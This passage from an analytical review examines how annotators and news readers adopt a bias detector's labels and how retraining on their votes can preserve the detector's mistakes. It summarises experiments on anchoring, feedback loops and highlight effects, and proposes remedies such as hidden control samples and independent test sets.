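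An experiment on news found a similar pattern. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, asked 124 Americans to classify short news extracts as left, centre or right. Participants then saw a GPT-4 model's answer with an explanation, and answered again. Average agreement (alpha) rose from 0.18 to 0.28, but the share of answers that matched the outlet's AllSides rating stayed at 47 per cent. The share of matching answers rose from 68 to 76 per cent where the model had matched the rating, and fell from 26 to 18 per cent where it hadn't. Confidence rose about equally in both cases.

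Participants initially disagreed with the model in 144 judgements and switched to its answer in 42 of them, or 29 per cent. The 30 per cent in the invented example is therefore realistic, at least for this task. People who read an explanation with three points of reasoning switched in 42 per cent of such cases, compared with 15 per cent for those who read a one-sentence explanation. A bias detector that explains its flags may be more useful to readers but also harder for them to correct.

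Wang and colleagues studied political leaning rather than linguistic bias, and an outlet's rating can be wrong for a particular extract. They also had no group that answered twice without seeing the model's output, so some of the extra confidence may have come from a second look.

Other researchers have used agreement between annotators to argue that hints from a model didn't influence them. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), annotators labelled multimodal posts for hate speech with a model's hints, then labelled 500 new posts without them. Kappa was 0.59 with hints and 0.57 without, and the researchers concluded that the hints had a negligible effect. The small difference is some evidence against heavy copying. But the annotators had already worked with the hints, which may have shaped their later judgements, and kappa doesn't measure how often their labels matched the model's. A better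 test would have compared separate groups labelling the same posts, one with hints and one without.

### What the surviving errors do to the next detector

Random errors in training labels partly average out, but the detector's errors are unlikely to be random. For example, it might always miss mild bias that comes from a single verb, such as "claimed", and colour these sentences grey.

A detector may wrongly colour sentences grey, meaning unbiased, when 70 per cent of readers judging alone would call each one biased. If readers do judge alone, their votes label 84 per cent of these sentences "biased". A new detector trained on those labels will give similar sentences a probability of about 0.84 and flag them, which corrects the mistake. If readers copy the detector's label 30 per cent of the time, only 48 per cent of the sentences get the label "biased". The new detector will then give similar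 sentences a probability of about 0.48, just under the usual cutoff of 0.5, and colour them grey again. The next readers see the same grey and produce the same 48 per cent, so the mistake can survive any number of rounds.

In this example, the new detector corrects the mistake only if the copying rate is below about 29 per cent, the point at which a reader's chance of being right falls to one half. Retraining on a mixture of old and new labels would slow any change. NewsUnfold had far fewer new labels than BABE, so BABE would have remained the main influence on the detector whatever the readers did.

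This arithmetic explains how a mistake persists, but a feedback loop could also make it grow. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this with faces in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. The researchers trained a neural network on these answers, then had new participants work alongside it.

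| Who judged | Sets judged "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First group of people | 53% |
| Network trained on their answers | 65% |
| New participants, before working with the network | 50% |
| New participants, in their last block of trials with it | 61% |

The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with a slight tilt towards "more sad", its bias was only three percentage points. When they trained it on random labels, 53 per cent of them "more sad", it labelled every set "more sad". If a model can't distinguish two kinds of example, it makes the fewest errors by giving them all whichever label is slightly more common. The invented detector turned a flag rate of 48 per cent into no flags for the same reason.

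Labels for linguistic bias are noisy too, so a detector could exaggerate a small skew in readers' votes in the same way. People seem less prone to this. When Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with human participants who had seen the first group's answers, the bias didn't grow. But news sentences give readers more information than a half-second view of faces, and readers may hold firmer opinions about them.

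### How highlights change what readers regard as bias

Copying affects a label while the suggestion is on the screen. Highlights may also have a slower effect if readers start to judge bias by the detector's criteria on their own. The participants who worked with the network always gave a first answer before seeing the network's, and these first answers drifted because the participants had learned its bias.

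Spinde and colleagues tested for this kind of learning in news, in the 470-person experiment described at the start. Human labels clearly affected people's later judgements, but the effect of a detector's labels was uncertain. The human labels and the test's correct answers both came from BABE, so the experiment shows that people can learn BABE's standard. Learning it improves their judgement only where that standard is right.

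The paper provides less evidence on whether people learn a detector's mistakes. The detector had an F1 of 0.814 on BABE, so perhaps four of the 23 labels it showed were wrong. The paper doesn't report how people later judged the kinds of sentences the detector gets wrong.

A second experiment, with 846 Americans, used whole articles. Participants compared two articles about gun restrictions, with or without markings, then looked for bias in an unmarked article about the James Webb Space Telescope. People who had seen biased phrases underlined did better in the second task. Highlighting whole sentences helped only when no phrases were underlined, and marking phrases typical of the left or right made people slightly worse at finding bias. The markings didn't come from a detector. The second task came right after the first, so we don't know how long the effect lasts.

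Hinterreiter and colleagues found a similar effect in their 2026 experiment with six indicators and 214 readers. The indicators appeared on nine statements about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Readers then marked biased words in six statements about abortion that had no indicators.

| Indicator seen earlier | Share of biased words found (recall) | Share of marked words that were biased (precision) |
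|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Gauge showing low, medium or high bias | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Highlighted words | 0.37 | 0.82 |

Unlike the gauge, the highlights also made readers better at telling biased words from unbiased ones. Readers' political agreement with a statement often mattered more than any indicator. Both indicators used the researchers' own annotations, so the labels readers learned from were correct by the test's standard. A detector that misses mild bias would produce low gauge readings and few highlights, and readers might well learn to mark less bias. Neither team deliberately showed readers misleading highlights to test this.

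Such learning would make the feedback loop harder to escape. If regular use of the site lowered readers' own accuracy on mild bias from 70 to 65 per cent, a vote of five readers would correct 76 per cent of the detector's errors on these sentences instead of 84, even with the colours hidden. If the colours were visible and readers copied them 30 per cent of the time, the vote would correct only 42 per cent.

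### People who check labels instead of assigning them

The *Media Bias Detector* shows people GPT-4o's answers first, then asks them to judge whether those answers are coherent and sound. Its website follows ten prominent online news publishers, including Fox News, the New York Times and the Guardian. Every day, GPT-4o labels articles by topic, type, tone and political lean, with five grades each for tone and lean. The site combines these labels so users can compare, for example, how two outlets cover immigration.

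It is hard to get people to agree about whole articles, and the researchers also argue that an article has no single true lean or tone to measure a label against. If a person disagreed with GPT-4o, that wouldn't show that GPT-4o was wrong. The researchers accept that independent labels could still be informative. Speed also matters because the site is meant to keep up with the news.

This kind of checking is a sensible way to catch blunders, but it can easily miss a consistent tilt. Suppose a fifth of an outlet's articles could fairly be labelled either "neutral" or "neutral leaning Democrat", and GPT-4o always chooses the second. A careful checker would approve every one of those labels, but the outlet's total would lean further towards the Democrats than if the model had split them evenly. Comparisons between outlets would suffer less if the tilt affected every outlet equally. The experts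 and ordinary news readers the team consulted valued human oversight, but it may have reassured them more than such checks justify.

The paper doesn't describe training GPT-4o on the approved labels, so the site itself doesn't create a feedback loop. Another team could create one by training a detector on those labels.

Hoxha and Qirici propose a similar division of work for their Albanian news articles. Editors would review the names the model extracted and any disputed tone labels, instead of annotating everything from scratch. This would save a lot of work, but editors would not see wrong labels that nobody had disputed.

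### Has anyone observed a full loop?

No published experiment appears to have observed a full feedback loop in media bias detection, so the risk of one is inferred from separate findings. To observe a loop, researchers would have to show readers a detector's labels, retrain the detector on the readers' answers, show the retrained detector's labels to more readers, and measure its errors at each stage.

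NewsUnfold came closest to testing the full feedback loop, but its researchers didn't show readers the retrained detector's output or test whether it still made the old mistakes. Glickman and Sharot measured how people influenced a network and how the network influenced people, but they used faces and didn't retrain the network on judgments from the people it had influenced. Beck and colleagues warn that errors annotators accept can pass into the next generation of models, but they didn't retrain a model in their experiment.

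There is good evidence for the first link in the loop, that people adopt suggested labels in subjective tasks. The evidence that readers learn bad habits from a bias detector is much weaker. The loop might also fail to form because developers keep their older human labels, or because they build the next detector on a better language model that detects bias the previous one missed.

Researchers could test for a feedback loop directly by randomly assigning readers to a news site with or without the detector's colours, then retraining a separate detector on each group's votes. After two or three rounds, they would test both detectors on sentences labelled by people who had never used the site. If only the detector trained on votes from readers who saw the colours kept its original mistakes, that would indicate a feedback loop.

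### Ways to keep the detector's errors out of its training data

The most obvious remedy is to hide the model's suggestion until the annotator has answered. *WhoSaidIt* did this, then had an expert review the cases where the person and the model disagreed. Annotators can't copy the model in their first answers, and the comparison can still reveal things they overlooked. But for a yes-or-no label, a review limited to disagreements can only keep the person's label or change it to the model's, and it misses the cases where both are wrong. The expert should therefore also review a random sample of cases where the person and the model agree.

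Hiding suggestions also doesn't stop people from learning the model's tendencies over time, as the experiment with faces showed. A site like NewsUnfold can't hide all its highlights, because readers visit to see them, but it could hide them on a random tenth of sentences and ask readers to vote on those.

These hidden sentences would also serve as a blind control sample. If *m*₀ is the share of votes that match the detector's label when readers can't see it, and *m*₁ is the share when they can, the copying rate is

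$$c = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{1 - m_0}$$

In the invented example, *m*₀ is 0.62 and *m*₁ is 0.734, which gives 0.114/0.38, or 30 per cent. If the votes are independent, about 260 of each kind would detect a difference that large four times out of five. NewsUnfold collected 1,950 usable votes in a week, so a control sample would have been feasible. Some of the blind votes should come from people new to the site, because regular readers may already have learned the detector's standard.

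Recording what each reader saw takes even less effort, and it lets developers weight votes properly. In the example, readers contradict a wrong label 49 per cent of the time and a right one 21 per cent of the time. A vote against the displayed label is 2.3 times as likely when that label is wrong, the same ratio as for a reader judging alone. A vote for the displayed label is weaker evidence, because readers confirm a right label 79 per cent of the time and a wrong one 51 per cent, a ratio of about 1.5. Simple majority voting counts both votes equally. A developer who stored only the votes couldn't correct for this later, especially once the site had changed detectors.

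Checking any of this requires a test set that the detector hasn't influenced. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends keeping a set of trusted labels strictly separate from prompts, fine-tuning and training data. That prevents a model from being tested on examples it has already seen, but it doesn't prevent anchoring. One way the guide lists to get trusted labels is to have a strong model label the texts first and people verify the labels afterwards. Schroeder's results suggest that this could inflate test scores, particularly for models similar to the one that supplied the first labels.

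The people who label a bias detector's test set should not see its output or any other model's, and ideally should never have used the site. The developers should keep the same test sentences through every round of retraining so that they can trace a persistent mistake from one detector to the next. They will also need to add new sentences occasionally, labelled under the same conditions, because the loaded words of one election may be out of use by the next.
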